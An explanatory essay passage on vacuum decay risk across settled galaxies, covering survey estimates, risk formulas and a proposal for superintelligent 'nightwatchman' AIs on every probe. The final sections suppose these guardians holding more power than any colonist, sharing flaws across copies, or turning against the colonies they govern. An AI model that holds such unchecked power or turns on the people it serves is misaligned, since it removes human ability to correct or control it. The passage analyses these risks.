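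In the online discussion of Carlsmith's talk on competition between values, one reader put the chance that anyone in our universe could cause vacuum decay at around 40 percent, a rough guess based on what the reader had heard from well-informed people.

Stone and colleagues also asked their physicists whether arbitrarily advanced technology could reliably start a decay if the vacuum is metastable. Eleven of the 20 answered zero, often reasoning that nature would already have started one. Five answered between 90 and 100 percent, reasoning that a sufficiently advanced civilization can do anything physics allows. The reported average is 18.8 percent, but the published answers, which also include 10 and 50 percent, imply an average of at least 25.5 percent. According to *Vacuum Decay*, the average was 36.3 percent among respondents who had published on the subject and were confident in their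 answers.

The five optimists' argument resembles the definition of technological maturity, but it isn't conclusive, because physics could allow a bubble to exist without allowing any process that reliably makes one.

### How the number of civilizations multiplies the risk

Even a weapon that is very hard to build could be dangerous if enough civilizations had the chance to try. In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025), Jordan Stone argues that settling many star systems makes disaster almost inevitable without extremely effective government. The philosopher Toby Ord similarly argues that a galaxy with 100 billion settled systems would face as much of this risk every century as a single system would in 100 billion centuries.

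If each of *N* civilizations independently has a chance *p* of causing the disaster in a century, the chance that at least one does so is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

Suppose there are 100 billion civilizations (*N*), and each has a one in a trillion chance (*p*) per century of using a weapon that destroys everyone. The chance that at least one does so is about 9.5 percent in one century and 99.995 percent over 100 centuries, although any single civilization would have only a one in 10 billion chance of being responsible over the longer period.

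The formula assumes that the civilizations' chances are independent, but the same laws of nature determine what is possible for all of them. Suppose there is a 25 percent chance that vacuum decay can be triggered. If it can't, even 100 billion civilizations won't trigger it, so the total risk can't exceed 25 percent, however many civilizations there are.

Advanced civilizations might not act independently either. Stone considers the possibility that they will converge on the same moral views, or that the same AI systems will run every star system. A shared decision not to try to destroy everyone could make the galaxy almost as safe as a single civilization.

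But convergence would have to be nearly complete. Suppose all but one in a million of the 100 billion systems are perfectly safe. If each of the other 100,000 has the same one in a trillion chance per century of causing a disaster, one would happen about every billion years on average, and small stars can burn for trillions of years.

Stone puts the probability that such disasters are real and could destroy a galactic civilization at 20 to 70 percent, "depending on the day". A reader of *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* objected that most of the proposed disasters either allow some defense, as self-copying spacecraft do, or depend on doubtful physics. This objection applies least to vacuum decay, because no known shield could stop it and a well-tested theory suggests it may be possible.

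### How far a bubble could reach

The expansion of the universe limits the damage. Distant galaxies are moving away from us, and light that leaves the farthest ones today will never arrive. *A chance the universe is already ending* puts the limit for vacuum decay at about 18 billion light-years, so a bubble that starts farther away will never reach us.

Anders Sandberg told 80,000 Hours that some settlers could go so far away that intelligence and consciousness would certainly survive somewhere. He was talking about settlement in general, but his point also answers part of Stone's argument. One reader of *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* applied it to probes leaving in opposite directions at almost the speed of light, since no single disaster could catch them all.

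*Destroying the universe* models this with settlers who spread from our galaxy at the speed of light. Some of the galaxies they reach trigger a decay immediately. A bubble that starts behind the settlers can't catch those at the frontier, because both move at the same speed. Let *r* be a galaxy's distance from us as a fraction of the greatest distance anyone leaving today could reach, and let *n* be the average number of decays within that distance. The galaxy survives with probability *e* to the power −*n*(1 − *r*²)/8. Averaging over all the galaxies gives:

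| Average number of decays | Share of settled galaxies that survive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 64% |
| 100 | 11% |
| 1,000 | 1.2% |

The share of galaxies that survives falls roughly in proportion to the number of decays once that number is large, so a few galaxies survive even a very reckless expansion. This holds only if the settlers are extremely fast, because slower settlers would eventually lose almost everything. If a civilization could trigger a decay a million years after settling its first galaxy, the frontier would have to move at more than 0.9999 times the speed of light to stay ahead of it.

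### A guardian on every probe

Punishment is useless against a disaster that leaves nobody to punish. Stone considers capping the resources any civilization may own. This could work if triggering a decay required a galaxy-sized accelerator, but civilizations could combine their resources, and someone would have to enforce the cap.

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes a more direct solution, which it credits to the AI Futures Project. Every probe that leaves the Solar System would carry a superintelligent "nightwatchman" AI, named after the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", which does little more than protect people and property. The AI would remain more powerful than anyone else in the colony. It would watch large industrial projects and computers, stop attempts to build forbidden weapons, and let new probes leave only if they carried a copy of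 it. People could otherwise govern themselves.

The guardians would also prevent colonies from stealing star systems or creating suffering on a vast scale, and they could enforce contracts between distant civilizations. A legitimate authority would send them new rules, but a warning about a newly discovered weapon could take 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way, and the discoverer could use the weapon at home long before then. Forethought therefore suggests that it may be better to delay settlement until people are close to technological maturity and know what the guardians have to prevent.

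An attacker would still need far fewer resources than the defenders. Suppose that triggering a decay takes the entire output of one star system, while guarding each system takes a millionth of its output. Guarding 100 billion systems would then take the output of 100,000 systems, so the attacker would need only 1/100,000 as much as the defenders. Yet the defenders could easily spare a millionth of their output.

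Reliability is a harder problem. For 100 billion guardians to have less than a 1 percent chance of even one failure, each one's chance of failure would have to be below one in 10 trillion. Copies of a single design might all share a flaw, and they would have power over every colony. Forethought suggests using several designs but recognizes that this raises the chance that at least one is bad. If each design has a 1 percent chance of a serious flaw, 100 designs have a 63 percent chance of including a flawed one. Using several designs would protect most colonies from a guardian that turned against them, but it would make vacuum decay more likely, because a single failure is enough to cause it.

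Forethought also admits that the plan could lock in bad rules. Rules that are hard to change could prevent moral and social progress, but a dangerous group could rewrite rules that are easy to change. Surveillance thorough enough to detect these weapons would conflict with some people's ideas of freedom and privacy.

The guardians could switch themselves off once the expansion of the universe had carried the settled galaxies so far apart that a decay in one could no longer reach the others. This would limit how long people lived under surveillance, but also end the protection against extreme suffering within each galaxy. Forethought would probably oppose the whole plan if nobody could guarantee that the guardians would enforce only their narrow set of rules.
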